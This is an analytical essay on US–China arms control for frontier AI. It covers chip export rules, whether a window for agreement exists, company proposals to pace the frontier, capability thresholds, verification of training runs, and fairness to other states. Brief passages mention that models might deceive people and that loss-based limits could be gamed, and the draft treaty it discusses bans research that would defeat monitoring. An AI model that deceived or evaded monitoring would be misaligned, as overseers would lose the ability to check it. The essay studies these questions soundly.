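The Seoul promises get a question mark because they concerned dangers that no model had yet clearly shown in 2024. The incident channel came two months after the July break-ins, which probably had more to do with its creation than any country's lead. Its terms get a question mark because the two leaders will share warnings with each other that other countries may need as much. Like the ban on bombs in orbit, the understanding on military operations came early, applies equally to both leaders, and forbids something that neither seems to want.

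The American chip rules are one country's law, not an international control regime. They come closest to supporting the claim that a lead causes controls, since their stated purpose is to keep a lead and only a country with a lead in chips could impose them. But the January rule loosened them while the United States still led, and Washington kept tightening the rules because Chinese firms were getting around them. Fear of losing the lead therefore explains the pattern at least as well as the lead itself.

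The difference in speed is clearest in a single week. The allies had signed their declaration by Monday 16 November, and the Commerce Department issued its data-centre rule the same day. On Friday Bessent described an understanding with China that has no text. On Saturday morning, after a decade of talks, 128 countries agreed to spend two more years on a document that may not bind anyone. One government can make an export rule alone, without inspecting a rival's laboratories or getting the consent of the country it is aimed at. American law also lets the Commerce Department skip public comment and bring such a rule into force the day it is published. This makes the rules easy to reverse too, as buyers learned twice between May 2025 and January 2026.

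## Is there a period in which an AI agreement is easier to reach?

The United States can change its chip rules quickly, but it can limit frontier AI jointly with China only when both governments want to. Many supporters of an agreement think there is now a "window", a limited period in which an agreement is easier to reach than before or after.

### Why the chance might pass

The argument has three premises. First, states give up less by limiting a technology before their armies and companies depend on it. Second, while nobody knows who will win the race, each side can accept a rule that may later protect it from the other. Third, once one side has won, it has no reason to bargain.

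The historical record best supports the premise that weapons are easier to give up early in their development. The Pentagon gave up its rifle laser when it had fifty prototypes, whereas the chance to ban missiles with multiple warheads was gone about two years after the first American test. Much of today's AI is already past that early stage, so only limits on capabilities it does not yet have would still come early. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reports that Maven, a targeting and planning system from the American company Palantir, had more than 20,000 military users by May 2025.

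The superpowers' record on the Moon fits the premise about uncertainty, since they accepted equal rules only while either might still land first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning a race is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and racing reduces each side's payoff by 10. If the chances are even, each side expects 40 from racing, so both prefer an agreement that gives them 50 each. If both know that the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the leader expects 70 from racing and its rival expects 10. The leader would then refuse an equal split, but both would still prefer a split of 75 to 25 over racing.

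Uncertainty makes an equal agreement easier, and an unequal one may remain possible for longer. But uncertainty does not help if both sides are overconfident. If each side puts its own chances at 80 per cent and wants at least 70 out of 100, no division can satisfy both. American leaders rarely talk as if the outcome were in doubt. When President Trump postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models in May 2026, he said that the United States was "leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way. He signed a weaker version in June.

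The premise that a winner has little reason to accept limits also has some support. After the Cold War the United States was far ahead in space and saw little reason to accept new rules there. But no lead over a rival superpower in nuclear weapons or multiple-warhead missiles lasted more than about five years, so a leader always had some reason to think about losing its advantage. AI would be different only if a lead could become permanent, for instance because the best model did the best research on the next one, and nobody has shown that this would happen.

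### Too little knowledge, then too much dependence

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic reason for not acting early in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they cannot foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

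Early ignorance about a technology can undermine plans to control it. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, the first plan to control nuclear weapons, relied on assumptions about uranium and reactor fuel that proved wrong. A treaty based on them would have needed rewriting within ten years.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar point about AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to trying to understand human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, so extra time is now worth having. If he is right, the window opened only recently. His company would have lost a lot from a pause in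 2023, which is a reason to check his claim against other people's judgement.

Fujimoto and Benz, however, say in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", since governments are still working out what they want from military AI. For now, they favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than limits. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is one such measure.

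Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. For treaties, this favours agreements with an expiry date, like the first Intelsat agreement, and thresholds that members can revise. States could reach such an agreement early, even if negotiators did not yet understand the technology, but it would also be easier to abandon.

### Agree now, or build a lead first?

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* for restraint before a technology takes on military forms that are hard to restrict. In April 2026 their centre, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, brought more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies to Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers then published seven principles on AI and nuclear and biological weapons,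 including that people must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A second meeting will follow in April 2027.

These principles are not binding, and established forums are doing no better. Shaw and his co-authors note that negotiators at the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference removed every mention of AI from the draft. But the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit also started as a non-binding text, and it became a treaty a little over three years later. It helped that neither superpower much wanted those weapons. The leading states may not much want AI control over nuclear launches either, but they do want more capable models.

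The most detailed plan for acting early comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits would depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

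| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Smaller training runs | Free |
| Chips | No more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites |
| Research | No work that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat the monitoring |
| Countries outside the coalition | Export controls and sanctions, then disruption of their projects if necessary |
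| Duration | Until researchers can show that superintelligence would be safe, possibly decades |

The ban would start at about a twentieth of the computing that OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 in 2023. People could keep using existing models. The chip limit follows from the training limit, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations if each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore do little harm quickly, though it could pass the lower threshold in about a week.

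The plan avoids the worst flaw of the Baruch Plan, because neither country has a superintelligence that it could keep while the other disarmed. In that respect it resembles the 1949 idea of a mutual pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb. But other countries could have detected a hydrogen bomb test from a distance, while inspectors under this plan would need continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first. The plan would also stop work that the leading companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on. Leading states gave up something they were paying for in only about three of the sixteen regimes counted earlier.

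Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. In 2025 they thought the plan would work technically if governments adopted it then, but less well once chips had spread and AI was speeding up its own development. Their case for a window therefore depends mostly on verification.

Others want to build a lead before bargaining. Ferguson quotes a May 2026 statement in which Anthropic urged American policymakers "to lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities" by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. According to the statement, this could give America about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines this aim with diplomacy, calling for the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The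 best reason for this approach is that a leader two years ahead has time to slow down, while one seven months ahead can hardly do so alone.

American governments have tried before to use a technological lead to get a rival to agree to controls. Nitze hoped in 1952 that getting the hydrogen bomb first would help bring the Soviet Union to an agreement, but the Soviets tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months after the Americans. The United States also led in multiple warheads, but the two sides agreed no limit on them while that lead lasted. Leading states have won concessions from parties that needed something from them. Russia, for example, cut back its rocket deal with India because it wanted access to the American launch market. China wants American chips less than it did, and it can reasonably expect to narrow the gap in AI by waiting.

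A plan to lock in a lead can also alarm the rival. Ferguson compares the present with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. He fears that China might act before its systems become hopelessly inferior, perhaps by asserting control over Taiwan and its chip factories. He argues for détente and AI arms control instead of an attempt to lock in a lead. Stalin responded in 1945 with a crash programme to build his own bomb. China's drive to make its own chips looks more like that than like preparation for a strike on the leading state, though China could be doing both.

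### Wait for clarity, or refuse?

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period comes before artificial general intelligence (AGI), when rivals don't know what the other side can do. Uncertain states tend to assume the worst. She therefore favors moving through this period quickly, with enough openness for governments to see test results and the scale of training. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to forecast how a crisis might develop, and might misread each other less.

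Better information has helped arms control before, as satellites did with SALT I. But clear evidence of who is ahead can frighten the side that is behind. By late 1961 American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had few long-range missiles, and Washington said so in public. That was probably one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year.

Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He thinks speed is the danger, because companies in a hurry cut corners. Three leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. The time for outside testing before release had already shrunk from months in some cases to days or weeks. This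 counts against Kreps's hope that a fast race could also be an open one.

The argument against any agreement rests on distrust. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect American courts to enforce a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party prevents its enforcement in China. They add that China is behind in models and chips, so it gains from any rule that slows everybody else. They would have the United States develop AI as fast as possible and deny China and its allies chips, manufacturing tools and skilled people, without seeking China's consent.

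Dodge and Hochberg's examples of cheating, Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union, are real, and the secret Soviet germ weapons programme was worse than most. But some cheating came to light in time to matter. In 1983 American satellites found a radar in Siberia that broke the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet Union later agreed to dismantle it. Whether China would cheat successfully therefore depends on what others can see, and large data centres are easier to see than laboratories growing germs. Dodge and Hochberg's view that meaningful verification of AI is impossible against such a rival is plausible for small models and software, but much less so for the largest training runs.

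Their alternative depends on how long the West can withhold what China needs. They cite estimates of five to ten years, in a part of the paper that they say an AI model largely wrote. Even if those estimates are right, the policy would work only for that long, and the United States would then face a stronger China without an agreement.

### Buying time

In the autumn of 2026, company heads made proposals meant to create a period for setting limits on AI. If rivals agreed to slow down together, they would gain time to learn what needs limiting before it is too late to limit it. In June, Anthropic had already suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on the agreements on intermediate-range missiles, according to Scientific American. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the suggestion was a genuine call to slow down.

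By September Amodei had two new reasons for concern. One was that AI was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become much faster since the summer. The other was the July break-ins. He hoped that slowing down would allow "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability.

In November, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later models. Anthropic will start with 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. So a short delay can be useful even if it barely changes when superintelligence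 arrives.

A waiting period would probably delay superintelligence very little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Four months is about a third of the shorter period that Amodei wanted. The result depends on a forecasting model of events that have never happened, but the reason for it is simple enough to hold in most such models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer grossly inadequate.

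The effect on rivals matters as much. If American companies slowed by four months and Chinese companies did not slow at all, a seven-month lead would shrink to three. The lead would shrink less if Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, because slower American progress would slow them too. American companies may also need government help to coordinate, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei says only that some forms of coordination are legally challenging.

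Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the company proposing the pace is currently winning the race. This applies the earlier claim about terms to companies. A rule that makes every company wait would tend to preserve their current ranking, although the company with the best new model would also give up the most by not using it.

### A limit on what?

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This limit would be preventive, because nobody has yet passed the levels in question.

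A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. If it gives the correct piece a probability of one in four each time, its perplexity is 4, and if it gives one in two, its perplexity is 2, so a lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm, which they call the loss. Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's own models, although he writes that they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

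Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss gives no information about the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A limit on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy to game, and push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Chip designers and missile makers responded to thresholds in the same way with the H800 and the M-11. OpenAI's plan would combine loss with other measurements, which would help if the companies could agree on them. Kaplan has offered to work on shared measures.

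OpenAI's figures may also show how quickly the period in which an agreement is easier to reach is ending. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses them for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Their pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

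How much this means for the race is uncertain. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up after two years of failing to scale up its pretraining (gw, *gw's Shortform*, 2026). If so, the jump would be a single event at one company. METR has noticed that general indexes of AI ability do not show the same break. Its researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The sevenfold figure is good evidence that pretraining improved quickly at OpenAI in 2026, but weak evidence that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

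### When better checking makes agreement harder

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would only warn each other about large training runs. Each would declare any run above a set amount of computing and let the other monitor it. Daley chooses this modest case because it allows both countries to continue developing AI. Even so, a leader that expected a small advantage to become permanent would have no reason to join.

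Even under this agreement, inspections can create a cycle of distrust. Inspectors need information about chips, power and network traffic that can also reveal how a laboratory works or how fast a country could mobilise its computing. The inspected country therefore restricts what it hands over. This raises doubts about its compliance, which opponents of the agreement in the inspecting country use to demand stricter checks. Those checks are more intrusive, so the inspected country worries more about spying.

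AI makes each step worse. Better analysis would help inspectors spot a hidden training run, but it would also let them infer more from seemingly harmless data, including data they had stored for years. Better algorithms would let a developer build a dangerous model below the threshold. Some models also improve by doing more computing when they answer, which a limit on training would not cover. Coe and Vaynman showed that two states could always reach a deal if inspections were harmless, and Daley argues that progress in AI makes such inspections harder to design.

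A small version of this problem has already occurred within one country. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators unusually wide access in October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An American company that keeps such evidence from the public is unlikely to want Chinese inspectors to see it.

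Daley suggests designing equipment that shows whether a state is complying and reveals as little else as possible, and testing it jointly before governments take fixed positions. Engineers solved a similar problem with the missile-factory sensor under the INF Treaty. It is unknown whether anyone can do the same for a data centre against a determined government. The system would also need to detect a forbidden training run before the developer has finished and copied the model, or the warning would come too late.

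### Years of diplomacy, months of lead

The record of arms control looks discouraging when set beside the pace of AI.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| From first demonstration to agreement, for the middle of the twelve late regimes | About 26 years |
| Technical preparation for the complete nuclear test ban | About 20 years |
| Negotiating SALT I and the ABM Treaty | 30 months |
| Negotiating the UN resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit | About a month |
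| American lead in multiple warheads | 5 years |
| American nuclear monopoly | 4 years |
| Average lag of Chinese AI models behind American ones since 2023 | 7 months |
| Anthropic's estimate of how long rivals would need to match its Mythos model of April 2026 | 6 to 18 months |
| Delay to superintelligence from a 60-day wait, in one forecast | 4 months |

The 26-year figure mostly reflects the time before governments wanted a rule. Once they wanted one, they could move quickly. The final talks on the partial test ban took two weeks, and the blinding-laser protocol followed about six weeks after the Pentagon changed its position. But the quick agreements needed no inspectors. If AI talks took as long as those on SALT I and the best score on Epoch AI's scale rose at its earlier rate, it would gain about 35 points during the talks, more than four times the gap between Chinese and American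 models.

This suggests that within a window of a year or two, governments could agree to give notice of accidents, keep people in control of nuclear launches, or share test results. They would struggle to agree on limits that need new monitoring equipment, unless engineers had already tested it. Scher and colleagues wrote a full draft treaty partly so that it would be ready if leaders suddenly wanted one.

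### What would open or close the window

| Event | Likely effect | Basis for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| A serious accident or attack involving AI | Opens it | The Cuban crisis came before the partial test ban, and the July break-ins came before the US–China channel, but Hiroshima produced no agreement |
| China catches up with the United States | Opens it for mutual limits | Rough parity fitted seven of the sixteen regimes |
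| Both sides test monitoring equipment | Opens it | The groundwork for the complete test ban |
| One side becomes sure of a lasting lead | Closes it | American attitudes to space rules after the Cold War; a lasting AI lead is a guess |
| Dangerous models need far fewer chips | Closes it for limits on computing | Better algorithms already reduce the chips needed, but nobody knows how far this will go |
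| Armies build frontier models into their weapons and planning | Closes it for military limits | Watts's finding about weapons already in use |
| A crisis over Taiwan | Either | A guess, since it could frighten both sides into talking or end the talks |

Governments can influence some of these events. Vaynman and Volpe, in the same volume as Kreps and colleagues, propose that leading states and companies enforce standards such as watermarks or separate hardware to make military AI easy to recognise. If that worked, it would remove one of the two features that they think make AI so hard to control, and a period in which an agreement is easier to reach could last longer.

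The argument that there is only one chance to reach an agreement depends most on its least certain premise, that an AI lead will become permanent. The only evidence for this is forecasts. If AI leads continue to last only months, the United States and China may get several chances, as the superpowers did between 1946 and 1972. Each missed chance would still be a setback, because the largest training runs are easiest to monitor while they need thousands of scarce chips.

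## What would make an agreement written by the leaders fair to the rest?

If the United States and China agreed on limits for frontier AI, they would probably write the rules between themselves, as the superpowers did for nuclear weapons in orbit. About 190 other states would have to live with the result. Hardly any of them could train a frontier model, but these models will affect their security and economies.

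People may call such an agreement unfair because of who wrote it, because it allows some states what it forbids to others, or because of how it divides benefits and risks. Any one of these complaints can be true without the others. The superpowers settled the text on orbital weapons almost alone, but it binds every member equally. Mexico and Italy helped improve the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet its rules are openly unequal. The Moon Agreement of 1979 promised poorer countries a share of mining profits, but the main space powers stayed out, so the promise has brought them nothing.

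### Can an unequal agreement be justified?

The best argument for an unequal agreement is that the states left out might be safer with it than without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would lose 100 in an AI disaster, and that any agreement between the leaders cuts the chance of one to a quarter. Without an agreement, the state gains 10 from AI. Equal rules slow its use of AI a little, and unequal rules a lot.

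| | Gain from AI | Net result if the danger without a deal is 20 per cent | Net result if it is 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | −10 | 8 |
| Unequal agreement | 4 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Equal agreement | 8 | 3 | 7.5 |

If the danger is 20 per cent, a state that refuses the unequal agreement on principle ends up 9 points worse off. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted unequal terms for a similar reason. They preferred neighbours without nuclear weapons.

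The leaders decide what is on offer, and they also create most of the danger. Another state can decide whether to sign an unequal agreement by comparing it with no agreement. But whether the leaders are treating that state fairly depends on whether they could have offered an equal agreement instead. If they could have, the state may be right to sign and still have good reason to complain.

The argument also depends on how large the danger is. If it is only 2 per cent, the unequal agreement leaves the outsider much worse off; at 8 per cent, the two options leave it equally well off. States without frontier models cannot test them, so they rely on estimates from the companies and governments that would keep the models. The UN's new scientific panel could give them a more independent estimate, which may be its most useful job.

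The standard objection to unequal rules is that they need a credible promise of later equality. Suppose researchers learn to build powerful AI safely. The danger is then close to zero with or without an agreement, but a state still under the unequal terms gets 4 instead of the 10 it could have had. Safety can therefore justify unequal rules only while the danger lasts, and outsiders need some assurance that the rules will become equal afterward.

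A promise from the leading states may matter more in an AI agreement than it did in the nuclear treaty, because few governments wanted a bomb and nearly all of them want AI. The five nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament and still have their weapons, yet nearly every other member has stayed in the treaty. India did want the technology that the nuclear and missile rules withheld. It resented both sets of rules for decades and built its own.

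### What other states ask for

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth international AI summit, the first held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). In the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), 87 countries recognised the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy" AI, and took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and sets no limits on anyone's models. The United States, China and Russia all endorsed it, which suggests that it required little of them.

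Poorer countries mostly want AI for practical reasons. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes governments from Nairobi to Jakarta that see it as a way to improve public services and raise productivity. They want access and skills more than a frontier laboratory of their own.

Several African governments also want a part in writing the rules. Shortly before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, Morocco's ambassador to the UN, Omar Hilale, called for an inclusive global framework (Whitehead 2026, *Morocco's UN Envoy Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance*). *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello 2026) explains that the dialogue was an attempt to widen a discussion that countries with little AI capacity had hardly been able to influence. In September South Africa wanted the General Assembly to commit to developing a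 global framework (Whitehead 2026, *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework*). Two campaign groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, went further in their *Joint statement* (2026), which calls for a "Global South-led AI paradigm".

China has offered these countries the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which its premier proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa are members, but India is not. WAICO will train people, match suppliers of AI with customers, and support the UN's work on AI. A council of members will make decisions, and any state may apply to join.

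The day after the signing, Xi (2026) warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI" in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. This is not much help for a problem of this size. Even if China gave all the training places to WAICO's other 36 members, each would get about 28 a year.

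WAICO members get a seat on the council and some practical help, which partly answers the complaints about authorship and benefits. The organisation has not set any limits, so unequal limits are not yet an issue. Veronika Blablová of the Slovak institute CEIAS notes in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that WAICO treats governance mainly as spreading AI to states that lack it. Limits on the most dangerous systems would be a separate and harder negotiation. Brazil and Mexico already want binding limits on autonomous weapons, but demands for limits on frontier models are much less prominent in these documents.

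### Are safety rules a way to keep others behind?

In the same speech Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint clearly aimed at Washington. American documents give it some support. The Commerce Department justified its January 2026 chip rule by citing the need to maintain technological superiority. CNAS (2025) advised the American government to help other countries get useful AI applications, partly to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". It also recommended safeguards to keep Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from overtaking the United States in computing. A Gulf government could reasonably conclude that Washington wants it as a customer, not a competitor.

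The complaint is also a good bargaining position for China. A country that is behind gains from any rule that spreads the technology, and from persuading others that limits are a trick. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, sees Beijing's technology exports and its talk of fairness as parts of one strategy, in which the exports give China power abroad and the talk makes its state-centred approach respectable. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that freely available Chinese models are a chance to make other countries dependent on China's technology. The United States has the same ambition. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said in New Delhi, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack."

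In May, Basu thought developing countries had not backed China's new institutions. The signing two months later made part of that judgement out of date, but joining WAICO commits a country to very little, and many of its members still deal with both sides.

Xi has also begun to speak more seriously about safety. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a risk consultancy, observes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while China's models lagged. Their tone changed as the models neared the frontier. Perhaps governments take safety rules more seriously once the rules no longer threaten to hold them back. It is equally possible that the dangers look more real to a country building strong models itself.

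Since both sides have interests in the argument, a better test of a proposed rule is whether it binds the state that proposes it. Refusing to sell chips to China costs American companies some sales. A limit on the largest training runs would stop those companies from building their next models, so it is hard to see as a way of holding others back. Outsiders have good reason to distrust the chip rules, but less reason to distrust a limit like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Amodei's plan combines coordination on safety with strict export controls, which makes China more likely to see the safety proposals as part of an effort to hold it back.

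Rules on publishing model weights are a harder case. A ban would apply to every company equally, but it would hurt poorer countries most, because a free download is their cheapest way to get a strong model. It might still be justified on safety grounds, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. Schaefer notes speculation that Chinese companies may stop publishing weights even without a ban, because training costs and risks are rising. A government that relies on free Chinese models has no guarantee of getting the next one.

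### What the designs would give outsiders

Several Western proposals offer other states something in return for accepting limits. The important question for each is who would enforce the promise once the leader no longer needed partners.

| Design | What outsiders would get | What they would accept | Who could enforce the promise to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Model access, computing, training or cash | Safety rules and export controls | The members, led by the states that made the promise |
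| Access in return for restraint | Strong models for peaceful uses | Control over chips and large training runs | Only the supplying countries |
| Intelsat-style project | Some profits, model access, promises about sovereignty | No very large training runs without permission | The founding partners, through technical locks |
| Worldwide shareholding | Profits and votes in proportion to what they buy | No special limits | The host country's courts |

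In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that members regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and stop non-members from undercutting them. Most states could join, and the poorer ones would help decide how to share the benefits, which might be through subsidised access to models, computing reserved for running them, or money. An international body would set safety standards, members would write them into national law, and a member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models.

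No form of sharing fully protects both the leader and the recipient. A recipient could keep shared chips or model weights if the leader broke its word, but O'Keefe warns that a state might take them and then leave the agreement. The leader can avoid this problem by sharing benefits it can switch off, such as online access to a model, but these leave the recipient dependent on the leader.

Expulsion would also work much better against Kenya than against the United States, which designs the chips. It would have to worry mainly about Taiwan, the Netherlands and other allies that control essential steps in making chips. O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain the more powerful members but does not work them out.

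In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023), Paul Scharre of CNAS described a simpler bargain in which countries that accepted controls on chips and large training runs would get easier access to very capable models for peaceful work. Carl Robichaud doubted in the same article that they would need the help. He reasoned that poor countries lack the expertise and capital for nuclear power, but might be able to get AI through the market.

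His doubt looks weaker now that governments have begun to control access. Blablová mentions that the United States briefly required export licences for foreign use of Anthropic's models. A promise of access is now worth more than it was in 2023, but mainly because the government making it can also withdraw access.

The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which adapts Intelsat's first agreement to a joint project to build artificial general intelligence. Nine founders would run it: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would get 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that do no very large training runs without permission and do not attack members, would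 share 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Companies could buy these shares but could not vote.

Half of the reserved 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. If about 190 countries qualified, India, with nearly 18 per cent of the world's people, would get about 0.9 per cent. The United States, with about 4 per cent of the world's people, would hold 52 per cent, though it would pay for its shares. Forethought concedes that the choice of founders is "unjust to most of the world's population" but doubts that Washington would accept anything much more equal. It compares the plan with an American project in which other countries would have no votes.

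The voting rules would protect outsiders even less than these shares suggest. Major decisions, including changes to the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just enough to decide everything alone. If companies bought all the shares for sale, and the count excluded non-voting shares, the American share of the votes would rise to about 68 per cent. Forethought's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to consent to major decisions, which would still restrain Washington, but the draft treaty text omits this condition. Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong, and this omission would be easy to fix.

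The plan includes unusually concrete protections against American defection. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut all of them down. If the engineering allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the model. These measures might work while the model exists only in the project's data centres, but they would do little if one government had secretly copied the unlocked weights or could train a similar model alone. They also protect only the founders. A country like Kenya would depend on the founders to defend its interests as well as their own.

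A different proposal leaves the work to companies and opens their shares to investors everywhere. Governments could buy in through state investment funds, perhaps with a cap of 20 per cent for any one country, and the host government would promise not to nationalise the company. Poorer countries would own little, since the richest 1 per cent of people hold almost half of the world's wealth. Wide shareholding could still be less unequal than a project owned by the American government alone, which would leave out about 96 per cent of humanity. Influential people in the host country would own the same shares as foreigners, which would make a general seizure unpopular at home. But the government could still force only the foreigners to sell, and they would have to seek help from its own courts.

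### Devices against lock-in

A duty to renegotiate helps only if the leader loses something when the talks fail. The nuclear powers can negotiate about disarmament forever while keeping their privileges. The United States, by contrast, still needed its partners' ground stations when the time came to replace Intelsat's temporary first agreement.

Forethought proposes that the members of its project agree on new terms five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. This timing is bad for the smaller partners, because the United States would need their chips, machines and money most before AGI existed and might hardly need them five years later. It would be safer for them to renegotiate while the United States still needed what they could withhold, for example each time the project wanted to train a model ten times larger than the last.

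Expiry dates put pressure on whichever side would lose most if the rules lapsed, and that may be the outsiders. In the invented example, the payoff for a state facing a 20 per cent danger would fall from −1 to −10 if the unequal agreement ended, so that state could not credibly threaten to let the agreement lapse. A better design would let only the privileges expire. The leader's extra votes could end on a fixed date unless the other members renewed them, while the safety limits continued.

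Rules can also apply to what a developer does instead of where it is based. The American chip licensing system announced in January 2025 sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), though the government later abandoned it. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, embargoed countries such as China could not buy the chips, and most of the world fell in between. A limit on computing or on dangerous abilities would treat a laboratory in Texas and one in Nairobi alike. It would also give no state a reason to rush a test before the rule took effect.

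An agreement can set the same limit for every country and still give some countries more power than others. Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ operations applies to every country, but the American-led project decides who may exceed it and when to change it. The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter and more equal because it bans training above 10²⁴ operations for everyone, including the leaders, but companies that have already trained larger models would keep them.

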